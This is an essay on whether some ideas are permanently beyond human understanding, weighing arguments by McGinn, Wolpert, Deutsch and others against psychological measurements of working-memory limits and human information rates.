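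The answer also depends on which species we count. Hundreds of thousands of the million species would be beetles, which do not each provide separate evidence about what a large brain can do. If we count only the seven other living species of great ape, *s* and *n* are both 7, and humans have one chance in nine of being the exception.

Writing is admittedly a convenient example, since we chose it knowing that humans succeeded. The same rule would have correctly predicted that humans would never run faster than sound. It works well for traits in which humans resemble other animals, but understanding is the trait in which they differ most. But "grasping reality fully" is a much harder test than writing, because a single gap is enough to fail it. Wolpert's conclusion may well be true, but the million species provide little evidence for it.

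He also argues that the range of mental abilities on Earth has kept growing, except during mass extinctions, so future creatures will probably have abilities that no living species has, including us. That seems plausible, and machines may develop such abilities before animals evolve them. But we may still be able to understand an ability we lack. For example, we can't find moths by listening for echoes, but we know how bats do it.

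### The dog and the question

The comparison with animals does not need Laplace's rule. McGinn and others use it as an analogy:

1. Rats, dogs and monkeys cannot grasp some things that are perfectly real, such as electrons.
2. They can't because evolution gave them brains that suit some tasks and not others.
3. Evolution gave humans their brains too.
4. So there may well be real things that humans cannot grasp.

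In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016), the philosopher Erhan Demircioglu takes the argument to claim only that closure is plausible. He compares it to Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century suggestion that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways, such as being lit by the sun and, in some cases, having moons. Nobody has found life there yet, but it was reasonable to look.

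Other animals' limits suggest similar limits in people only if people resemble those animals in relevant ways. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel argue that they don't, because people have language and can ask questions. Dennett discussed a cartoon in which a hippopotamus says it keeps thinking it's Tuesday. He wrote that no hippopotamus could think that, but that one able to tell us it was thinking anything at all probably could.

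Dennett also imagined a library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best explanation of free will in under 500 pages of short English sentences. If we can understand each sentence, he asked, couldn't we understand the book? Perhaps, but even the best such book will be bad if short English sentences are no good for explaining free will. A reader may also understand every sentence of a long argument without grasping the argument as a whole.

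In Kriegel's version, understanding a question requires knowing what could count as an answer. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, illustrates this with the question "What is John's weight?" Someone who understands it may not know John's weight, but knows that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Kriegel holds that a question is defined by its possible answers, so if we could not conceive of a solution to the problem of consciousness, we would not fully understand the problem. Rats are closed to trigonometry, but they never wonder about it. People do wonder about consciousness, so on this view they cannot be closed to it in the same way.

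This works well for questions about weight, because anyone who asks what John weighs already has the concept of a pound. It works less well for questions about causes. A fourteenth-century physician who wondered what caused plague could have ruled out some causes without the concept of a bacterium. Later physicians acquired that concept, so this was not a case of closure, but it shows that people can understand a question well enough to investigate it before they can form the thought that answers it. Kriegel's argument doesn't guarantee that they will always become able to form that thought.

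Demircioglu defends the analogy differently. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people can ask about any property, since they need only pick it out somehow, as a beginner does by asking what physicists mean by "space-time". But he argues that animals have two kinds of closure, one that comes from being unable to understand questions and one that doesn't. A dog can't tell red from green, for instance, and teaching it to ask questions would not give it the missing colour receptors. If some animal limits have nothing to do with language, then having language doesn't show that humans lack limits of that kind.

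Demircioglu's defence seems to succeed in its modest aim, but a creature that can state a question is much better placed than a dog. It can gather evidence, reject wrong answers, build instruments and leave notes for the next generation.

The objection from questions also leaves out questions that nobody can ask. Chomsky (2020) expects our minds to limit both which questions we can formulate and which we can answer. Wolpert gives the example of a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism that can't understand our questions about the universe or even what a question is. He wonders whether understanding reality might require something that is as basic as questions and answers but that we can't imagine. Neither Dennett nor Kriegel can rule this out by pointing to the questions we do ask. But Wolpert can't give an example, so for now it is only a possibility.

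### From bewilderment to closure

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of using "understand" in two senses without noticing. His 1989 paper calls the link between brain and consciousness "miraculous, eerie, even faintly comic", and in later work he describes how the head spins when one thinks about it. These remarks are about a failure of imaginative understanding, in that people can't picture how a lump of tissue could have feelings. But his conclusion, that people can never arrive at the true theory of how the brain produces consciousness, is about representational access.

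Vlerick and Boudry reply that people might discover the true theory, test it and use it while still finding it eerie, roughly as physicists do with quantum mechanics. McGinn accepts that people have access to modern physics, even though it conflicts with common sense. Bewilderment did not stop people from developing that physics, so being bewildered by the mind is weak evidence that neuroscience is beyond them. Vlerick and Boudry also object that McGinn argues about "mind" and "matter" in everyday terms and pays almost no attention to brain research.

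The charge is fair when applied to McGinn's bewilderment, but it only partly applies to his CALM conjecture. If people could form theories of only one pattern, and the true theory of consciousness did not fit that pattern, they could not represent it at all, whatever they felt. CALM's weakness is that it has so little evidence behind it. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

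### Finding a limit from the inside

It is also difficult to show that a particular subject is closed to human understanding. To show that people can never reach the true theory of consciousness, it seems we would need to have that theory so we could compare it with what human minds can do. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in the preface to his *Tractatus* (1921), where he wrote that to draw a limit to thought, we would have to be able to think both sides of it.

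In *Epistemology and biological limits* (2012), an interview with the philosopher James McGilvray, Chomsky says he sees no contradiction in investigating the scope and limits of our own ability to do science, though he doesn't promise that we will succeed. In another interview with McGilvray, *Biophysical limitations on understanding* (2012), he imagines a species that has learned everything it can and knows there are puzzles it can't formulate, which he thinks would be "ultimate boring".

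People have discovered some of their own limits. In the 1790s the chemist John Dalton noticed that a pink geranium looked blue to him by day and red by candlelight, while nearly everyone else saw no such change. He worked out that his colour vision was unlike theirs. So a person can learn that they lack an experience without ever having had it, although Dalton had other people to compare himself with.

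Some limits seem likely, because a brain that evolved for life on the savanna would have been very lucky to get everything it needed to understand all of reality, unless understanding is an ability that a mind has either completely or not at all. But as Jacob points out, saying that there are mysteries for humans is different from saying what they are. McGinn proposes consciousness, the self, meaning and free will. Chomsky suggests free will and the creative use of language, though he adds that we don't know whether these are mysteries or just unsolved problems. We can't use the arguments from biology to identify the mysteries, because those arguments would be just as convincing if scientists explained consciousness next year. A comparison like Dalton's would be more informative, but it would require a mind that grasps more than ours does, so we can't make it with rats and dogs.

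## The argument that human minds are universal, and its critics

In the arguments from biology, understanding is one animal ability among many, which makes a limit seem likely. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks this overlooks a discovery about computers. Some machines can carry out any computation that any other machine can, and Deutsch counts the human brain among them. He concludes that people are *universal explainers*, minds that can come to understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, no AI will have an idea that people could not eventually grasp.

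### What a universal computer is

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one square, looks up what to do in a short table of rules, writes a symbol, and moves one square left or right. Turing modelled it on a clerk doing sums with pencil and paper. A machine with one table might add numbers, and one with a different table might put names in alphabetical order. Turing proved that a single machine could do the work of any other if it had the other machine's table on its tape. A computer that can do this, given enough time and memory, is universal, or *Turing-complete*.

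Very simple hardware is enough for universal computation. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch points out that his washing machine contains a universal computer. Manufacturers used to build circuits that could only run a washing machine, until general-purpose chips became so cheap that it was easier to program one. Pinker replies that nobody should try to play video games on that chip. Both are right, because the chip could compute every frame of a game with enough extra memory, but each frame might take all day.

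*Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity*, a summary of the 2011 book in which Deutsch made his case, explains universality through numerals. Roman numerals get unwieldy as numbers grow, because if M, for 1,000, is the largest symbol, a million takes a thousand Ms. With ten digits, and the rule that a digit's place determines its value, people can write any whole number compactly. A new notation might be shorter, but it could not express any whole number that ours can't. But these digits are universal only for whole numbers. Nobody can write out π in full with them, because its digits never end. So anyone who calls a mind universal has to say what it is universal for.

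### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out his reasoning in Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain can run any program that any computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can overcome those limits, because whatever technology makes another mind faster or gives it more memory can do the same for theirs.
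3. If another mind has special hardware for some kind of thought, people can build a device that does the same job and connect it to a human brain.
4. Otherwise minds differ only in the programs they run, and people can acquire new programs.
5. So no mind has concepts that people could never grasp.

The first step combines the claim that a computer could simulate a brain with the claim that a brain can do whatever a computer can. The first claim follows if brains obey the known laws of physics, but the second doesn't follow from the first. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), the interviewer Brett Hall gives the example of a tree, which a computer could simulate but which can't simulate a computer. Deutsch agrees that a tree isn't a general-purpose machine.

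For people, the second claim is easy to check. Anyone who knows the multiplication tables up to nine times nine can multiply two thousand-digit numbers on paper while holding only a few digits in mind at a time. Turing's rules are no harder to follow than those of long multiplication, so a person with enough paper is a universal computer, though a slow and error-prone one. Deutsch adds that visitors from Alpha Centauri could have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but unless our physics is wrong, they could not compute anything that ours can't.

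### The chimpanzee and quantum theory

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes Deutsch's reply in full. Deutsch says that if Rees means our brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that no amount of automation would help, Deutsch says, he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

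The second half of this reply conflates what humans can't explain with what no being could explain. A chimpanzee reasoning the same way would conclude that quantum theory was supernatural. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science writer John Horgan argues that Rees's view is more scientific, because natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Like other arguments from evolution, this one can't establish where the limits are.

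Deutsch gave Patel a better reason for rejecting Rees's suggestion. Anyone can say that an unsolved problem is beyond us, so he wants pessimists to explain why a particular thing is impossible, as mathematicians do when they prove that a problem has no solution. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to work on. It doesn't show that human understanding has no limits, and Deutsch acknowledges that no experiment could prove his own view wrong.

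Horgan also objects that even most physicists don't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch says he does. He accepts the many-worlds interpretation, on which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan asks whether something is an explanation if hardly anyone else finds it compelling. Popularity is a poor test of explanations, and many worlds has a sizeable minority of supporters. Still, experts who use the same equations can disagree about whether they understand them, so it would be hard to tell when a universal explainer had finished explaining something.

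### A very large notebook

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan holds a view close to Deutsch's. In Blackford's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something broadly similar is true of minds. In his view, billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, but we could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

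It would take a great deal of patience. Suppose a machine carries out 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second, and a person works through the same program by hand at one step a second. A year has about 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so one second of the machine's work would take the person

10<sup>15</sup> / (3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> years,

or about 32 million years without sleep. All eight billion people alive could finish it in about 35 hours if the work divided perfectly between them. Each of them would have carried out 125,000 steps, and none would have any idea what the machine had been thinking about.

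The philosopher John Searle published the best-known version of this problem in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and copies out the shapes it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the whole system, made up of the man, the rulebook and his notes, does understand Chinese.

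Both sides agree that the man in Searle's room doesn't himself understand Chinese, which is a problem for Egan's notebook whichever side is right. If a person simulated an alien's mind by hand, the alien's understanding might exist somewhere in the notebook, but the person wouldn't share it. Memorising the notebook might not help either. Searle added that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still not know what the conversation was about.

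However, people can often understand a result without doing the whole calculation, and they don't usually learn from one another by simulation. For example, 7<sup>1,000,000</sup> has 845,099 digits, but its last digit is easy to find. The last digits of 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 are 7, 9, 3 and 1, and the pattern repeats every four powers. Since 1,000,000 is a multiple of 4, the number must end in 1. Someone who sees this understands the last digit better than a clerk who spent years on the multiplication. So copying a second of the machine's thinking by hand would take 32 million years, but understanding an explanation of the result may take far less time.

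This helps Deutsch and Egan only where such a shortcut exists. One reply to *Are Human Brains Universal*, another LessWrong discussion, uses the board game Go as an example. Sometimes the only good answer to why one move is better than another may be that AlphaGo, a Go program, rates it higher. Perhaps a better teacher could find the reason, but it may just be a vast number of small considerations that together favour one move.

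### Adding to the mind

Deutsch would give people the faster computer rather than ask them to work by hand. But if the computer sits on a desk and prints out answers, its owner understands hardly more than the man in Searle's room. To share the computer's understanding, a person would probably need to make it part of their own mind.

Deutsch thinks this is possible in principle. Suppose a person is born without the part of the brain that provides love, or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could replace it. He thinks the person would then be able to love. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker doubts that a machine that did everything a brain does would necessarily feel anything. Deutsch answers that if feeling were something more than computation,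 the mind would be more than physical. Their disagreement matters a lot for love but less for quantum theory, since people can have an accurate theory without any particular feeling about its subject.

Deutsch also told Patel that apes could run a fully human intellect if someone transferred the program by making intricate changes to their neurons. He thinks this would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware.

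This admission undermines his answer to Rees. If the altered ape is still the same ape, then quantum theory isn't permanently beyond chimpanzees either, and Deutsch has shown only that our limits are no more permanent than theirs. If it isn't the same ape, because a new person occupies its brain, then if engineers rebuilt someone's brain to hold an alien's thoughts, the result might not be the same person either. In both cases, Rees's comparison still holds. To answer it, Deutsch needs a difference between people and apes that doesn't depend on surgery. The obvious one is that people can acquire new programs by learning.

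### Adults who struggle to read

Patel questioned this claim by asking whether adults who do badly on tests of basic literacy could explain quantum computing. By his account, 21 to 24% of Americans fall into the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey and can't find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip. But the survey's 1993 report found that many people in the lowest group could do simple tasks of this kind, and that about a quarter of the group were immigrants who may still have been learning English.

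Deutsch replied that brain damage does limit some people, but that so large a share of the population can't all have defective hardware. He thinks the rest lack the right software. Brett Hall, who shares Deutsch's views, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn a foreign language until they were forced to migrate, and then they learned one quickly. Deutsch thinks people who can't read a license could learn quantum computing, though they might first have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture.

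These examples show that people often fail to learn things that are within their abilities. They don't show that everyone could learn quantum computing. A better test would be to give willing adults several years of excellent teaching and see how far they got. Deutsch could still say that the software of anyone who failed was not conceptually ready. That might be true, but a person whose software stays unready for a lifetime still has a limit, whatever the cause.

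One weakness of the literacy objection is that if even one person understands quantum computing, it isn't closed to the human mind. Other people's failure to understand it doesn't show that human minds can't, just as a broken laptop doesn't show that laptops can't compute. One participant in *Are Human Brains Universal* thinks, without offering evidence, that nearly everyone in the discussion could understand any theorem by the mathematician Terence Tao if they devoted their lives to it and had experts to answer their questions. Another is confident, also without offering evidence, that a person with an IQ of 85 couldn't learn quantum physics.

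### From computing to explaining

Turing proved that some machines are universal for computation, but that doesn't imply that any mind is universal for explanation, which nobody has proved. A new computer with no software on it is Turing-complete but explains nothing. As Deutsch himself tells Pinker, a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language, but it doesn't come with that ability, and the hard part is creating the knowledge to write the program.

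Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that the human program has no superior. He observes that explanation, consciousness and related abilities all seem to have arrived in humans in a single jump. He knows of no good argument that they belong to different levels, so he "tentatively" assumes that they don't. On the same assumption, he concludes that a true AI would be a person and a general-purpose explainer, and that humans and AIs would "never be other than equal". The assumption is weak support for such a strong conclusion. Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks* also makes the conclusion harder to check. It says that what distinguishes the human brain "cannot be specified" in the way that all other attributes of programs can, and it is difficult to prove that a program is the best possible without specifying what it does.

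Patel questioned whether there was a single jump. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and leap at the handle. Patel thought this looked like a small theory followed by an experiment, which would mean that creativity can exist in a limited form and that ours might be limited too. Deutsch answered that cats inherit very sophisticated programs for moving through unfamiliar places, and that another cat would do the same in the same circumstances. He said that people around a campfire telling a story about a wolf are doing something that requires much less programming but that no wolf can do.

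If Deutsch is right about cats, animals give us no example of a limited explainer. That still wouldn't show that a limited explainer is impossible, or that we aren't one.

It might seem suspicious that the highest possible level of understanding happens to be ours. A participant in *Are Human Brains Universal* has a good answer. If there is a threshold, the first species to cross it would start building up knowledge much faster than evolution could change its brain, so any creature asking the question would probably be just above the threshold. But this would be equally true if there were higher thresholds. We would have started doing science soon after crossing the first one, and wouldn't yet have noticed the others.

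### Gödel's theorem and oracles

Wolpert, who expects evolution to have left us with severe limits, also uses mathematics to argue that our understanding is limited. He starts with the idea of a *formal system*, which is a list of axioms and a set of rules, precise enough for a machine to apply, for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for any such system that is free of contradictions and can do basic arithmetic, there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He constructed a statement that amounts to "This statement has no proof in this system." If the system is free of contradictions, the statement has no proof in it and is therefore true.

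Mathematicians can repair the gap by adding the statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has a gap of the same kind, and so does every system after it. Wolpert imagines aliens whose reasoning corresponds to a system later in this sequence. However we added to our brains, some aliens could always prove things that we could not.

His second argument concerns *oracles*, imaginary devices that instantly give the correct answer to every question of a certain kind. The best-known oracle determines whether any given program will ever stop. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would run forever if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true, so this oracle could settle the conjecture with a single answer.

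Turing showed that no ordinary program can correctly predict whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, called H. Someone could then write another program that runs H on its own code, then stops if H predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist. A machine with an oracle could answer the question for all ordinary programs, but it would fail in the same way on programs that use the oracle. Those would require a stronger oracle, which would have the same limitation, so this series also has no end.

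This mathematics is sound, but it doesn't place AI above people. An AI running on silicon chips is an ordinary computer. It has no oracle, and nobody knows how to build one. Quantum computers wouldn't help, because Deutsch proved that they can compute only the functions that Turing's machine can, although they may compute some much faster. Gödel's theorem applies to an AI that reasons by fixed rules just as it applies to a person who does. An AI might adopt a new axiom before we did, but we could adopt it too.

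Wolpert does apply the idea to AI in one case. He expects AIs to make agreements with one another through *smart contracts*, programs that carry out a deal automatically. Such contracts can contain any program, so no general method can predict what a network of them will do. He concludes that humans will soon be unable to work out what these networks will do, even in theory. But the AIs in the network would have no general method either. And people already understand many programs very well, even though nobody can predict what those programs will do in every case.

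Deutsch told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function *f* that nobody could compute, physicists could still write *f*(*x*) in their equations and study its properties. They could not make some predictions, but they might still understand the law. Wolpert says that limits like Gödel's are not his main concern, because his being able to describe them shows that they are not beyond conception.

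### Finite strings of symbols

The form of human mathematics worries Wolpert more. Every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set ("1 + 1 = 2" has five), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form, and he thinks our ancestors developed language largely for chatting around a campfire. He suggests it would be remarkably lucky if this form were also the right one for describing all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also believe that scent trails could describe everything.

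Finite strings cannot describe every real number, that is, every number with a possibly endless decimal expansion. We can put all finite strings in a single numbered list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can contain all the real numbers. So there are more real numbers than descriptions, and most real numbers will never have a description of their own.

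Our inability to single out some real numbers has done surprisingly little harm, because mathematicians can still prove theorems about all real numbers at once. Wolpert would say that such theorems only refer to things our minds can't take in directly. He asks what mathematics would be like if a proof could be infinitely long, or could spread out in several dimensions instead of running along a line. Mathematicians have studied some infinitely long sentences in papers of finite length.

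Wolpert's worry is more radical than the arguments from Gödel and Turing, because he doubts whether our whole way of writing things down is adequate. Like them, it also applies to AI, since a language model reads and writes finite strings, and the numbers inside it are finite strings of ones and zeros. To get past the limit, a machine would need to work on some other principle. Wolpert mentions proposals for computers that would be more powerful than Turing's. He also suggests that we could ask our more capable successors whether there is anything we can't conceive of, though their answer would have to reach us as a finite string of symbols.

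### What a better mind could still do

In *Are Human Brains Universal*, DragonGod calls one mind more *powerful* than another if it can learn to solve real-world problems that the other never could, and more *efficient* if it solves the same problems with less time or effort. Human civilisation can build aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees never will unless they evolve into something else. DragonGod can't think of anything useful a superintelligence could do that human civilisation couldn't do within the lifetime of the universe, even without building human-level AI.

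This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who could describe such an achievement in detail would be partway to achieving it. The alien anthropologists' report could include only their mistakes for the same reason. DragonGod replies that describing a problem is much easier than solving it, and that human languages should be able to describe any problem. Another participant answers that nobody can even state Fermat's Last Theorem in Pirahã, an Amazonian language that has no words for exact numbers, according to linguists who have studied it. But Pirahã speakers could borrow or invent number words, as speakers of other languages have done.

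Even if DragonGod and Deutsch are right that no idea is permanently beyond human understanding, quality superintelligence is still conceivable. This would be a mind that thinks better than we do, not just faster. It is conceivable because two universal computers can differ enormously in how well they use the same hardware. One of Blackford's readers gives the example of two chess programs, one of which was about 400 rating points stronger than the other on the same machine. By the standard formula, the stronger program should score about ten of every eleven points in games between them.

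A better method can save more time than any practical increase in speed. For example, a salesman who must visit 30 cities and return home has about 4.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible routes. A computer that checked 10<sup>15</sup> of them every second would need about 140 million years to find the shortest. In 1962 mathematicians published a method that builds up the answer from the shortest ways of visiting smaller groups of cities. It takes roughly 10<sup>12</sup> steps, which the same computer could finish in about a thousandth of a second. A mind that kept finding methods like this would be better than ours in a way that has little to do with how fast it runs.

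Students now learn that method in an ordinary computer science course, as Deutsch would expect. If all of a superintelligence's best methods were as easy to teach, people could understand them, though probably long after the superintelligence began using them.

DragonGod's best candidates for a real difference in kind are a mind that follows many trains of thought at once and a mind with a much larger working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Such a mind might use abstractions too large to fit in a human head. One of Blackford's readers made a similar argument against Egan, that a mind has to model many things simultaneously to grasp complex relationships. Paper removes this limit for long multiplication, because nobody needs to see more than a few digits at a time. But if understanding an idea required holding a thousand of its parts in mind together, a person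 with a notebook might check every part and still not see what they added up to.

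## Measurements of how much one mind can hold

Psychologists have measured how many things a person can hold in mind at once, and the numbers are small.

### Seven items, or four

The best-known paper on the subject, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) by the Harvard psychologist George Miller, reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard a tone from a set and identified it by number. They never confused the tones in sets of two or three, but often made mistakes with five or more. They could reliably sort tones into only about six classes, however many were used. In the other kind of experiment, people heard a list and immediately repeated it, managing about seven items.

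Miller warned against treating these as a single limit just because the numbers are close. He compared them using the *bit*, the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A binary digit, which is either 0 or 1, carries one bit. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about ten, because ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 1,024 things. In one experiment people could repeat about nine binary digits (nine bits) or about five such words (50 bits). Memory for a list therefore depends mainly on how many items it has, not on how much information they carry. Miller called these items *chunks*, meaning anything the person already knows as a unit, such as a letter, a word or a famous date.

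In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argues that the true limit is only three to five chunks, and that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. People often reach seven by grouping items or silently repeating them, as they do with phone numbers.

### Putting more into each chunk

Most people could not repeat this string of 18 binary digits after hearing it once:

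0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0

Miller describes a way to make such strings easy to remember. A person first splits the string into threes: 011 101 010 111 001 100. They then turn each group into a number by counting a 1 in the first place as four, in the second as two and in the third as one, so 101 becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The whole string becomes 3 5 2 7 1 4. To recover the original, they turn each number back into its group of three.

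Miller reports that Sidney Smith tried several codes like this on 20 people, who could at first repeat about nine binary digits. After studying their code for five or ten minutes, all of them improved, but less than Smith had hoped, because they translated so slowly that they missed the next digits. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and he could repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake, which is only ten chunks if the digits are grouped in fours.

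Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, took this much further with one student. He spent more than 230 hours listening to random digits and repeating them back, and the longest list he could manage rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged the groups into larger groups so that he could recall them in order. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson report that after 18 months he had reached 70 digits and showed no sign of levelling off.

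His memory for letters did not improve, and he could repeat only about six consonants when the experimenters read them to him. If the training had enlarged his general memory capacity, he should have done better with letters too. He had instead learned a very good code for digits, based on race times, which was no use for consonants.

Other people have learned the same skill, which suggests that it doesn't require an unusual gift. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes teaching two people with average memories to recall strings of 80 to 90 digits. The two learners turned digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and imagined placing these along a familiar route. Chase and Ericsson also mention expert telegraphers who could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse code message.

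Chase and Ericsson propose that experts store knowledge in long-term memory with labels that let them retrieve it almost immediately. They describe this as an expansion of working memory, though it may be clearer to say that working memory stays the same size but gives access to more. A runner who remembers four digits as "near the mile record" holds one thing in mind and uses it to recall all four. Paper works similarly, except that the page stores the digits and the person retrieves them by glancing at it. Both methods suit tasks that a person can do a few pieces at a time.

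### Ideas that need several parts at once

Some problems seem to require a person to consider all the parts together. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 7 out of ten and frozen chocolate cake 6, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4. Freshness adds one point to chocolate cake and four to carrot cake, so its effect depends on the flavour. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction. In a three-way interaction, that difference of three points would itself depend on something else, such as whether the cakes have icing. In a four-way interaction, which most readers will probably find hard to follow, the effect of icing on that difference would depend on a fourth thing, such as how much fat the cakes contain.

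In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked 30 academics and graduate students who had experience with such data to choose the wording that correctly described a bar graph. Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars. To check that people weren't simply struggling with more bars, the researchers compared one four-variable problem with two three-variable problems that had the same 16 bars in total.

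Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. On a five-way interaction, participants did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues conclude that people can relate about four variables at most at once. In a statement, the University of Queensland (2005) said that confidence also dropped, and warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simpler version of the problem and make the wrong decision.

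This limit is more relevant to understanding than the limit on lists. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, had already proposed measuring a problem's difficulty by how many variables a person must relate to one another, rather than how many items they must store. Experiments on word lists also suggest that connections are the difficult part. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that people made more mistakes as lists got longer, usually by confusing the right word with another from the same list, because they remembered the words but lost track of where each one belonged.

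However, anyone who can subtract can calculate a five-way interaction. Subtracting the graph's 32 bars in pairs gives 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs gives 8, and then 4, 2 and finally 1. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. The last result is the size of the interaction. Someone who calculates it has representational access to the interaction, because they can describe it exactly, but they may have no more imaginative understanding of it than a schoolchild has of a tesseract.

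Chunking can also make it easier to relate several things at once. Speed relates distance to time, but a driver thinks of it as one quantity, which leaves room to relate it to other things, such as braking distance. But a chunk hides its parts, so a person has to unpack speed again to work out what happens to it when the distance triples and the time doubles. Physics students learn to do this on a larger scale with Einstein's main equation for curved space-time, which fits on one short line but stands for ten equations.

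In one sense, any idea can be split into small parts. Any rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from a set of yes-or-no facts can be built from steps that each combine two facts, which is how a computer chip works. But Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1949 that nearly all rules on *n* facts require at least roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* steps. For a hundred facts, that is about 10<sup>28</sup>, too many for any machine to follow. Some other rules have millions or billions of steps, which a computer can apply but a person can't take in. If part of the world worked like that and had no simpler description, people could check any step and still never grasp the whole.

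Halford's experiment leaves open whether people could learn to understand five-way interactions. His participants had experience but not 230 hours of training, and before training, recalling 79 digits would have seemed just as hopeless to the student who later learned to do it. A better test would be to have volunteers work with five-way interactions for a year, then check whether they could predict new cases and explain them without doing the subtractions. If they still could not, that would be some of the best evidence available that a fixed feature of the brain blocks certain ideas.

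### Ten bits a second

People's thinking also seems slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing, playing a video game or memorising cards. They calculate the rate from the number of different things a person could have done in a given time. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

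People take in information slowly even when their fingers are not the main obstacle. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

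Zheng and Meister also consider an artist who paints whole cities from memory after a helicopter ride. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, from a 45-minute flight, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. The eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times the rate of human behaviour, which is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained this ratio.

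The figure of 10 bits per second is very approximate. Their own list of measurements runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits up to 45 for reading and 50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimate only 3 or 4 for the control of attention. The rate may also vary. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had people follow a moving target and found that the rate rose as the task got harder.

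The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei has a more basic objection. He told The New York Times (2024) that he accepts the figure for conscious tasks, but that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and his colleague Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. The objection matters for understanding because people may do some of their thinking unconsciously, as experts do when they sense that an answer is wrong before they know why.

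The measure also ignores most of what makes a thought difficult, because it tracks only how quickly people choose among possible actions. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. By the same rule, a jury that deliberates for three weeks and reaches a verdict produces at most one bit, as does a mathematician who works for ten years and decides that a conjecture is true.

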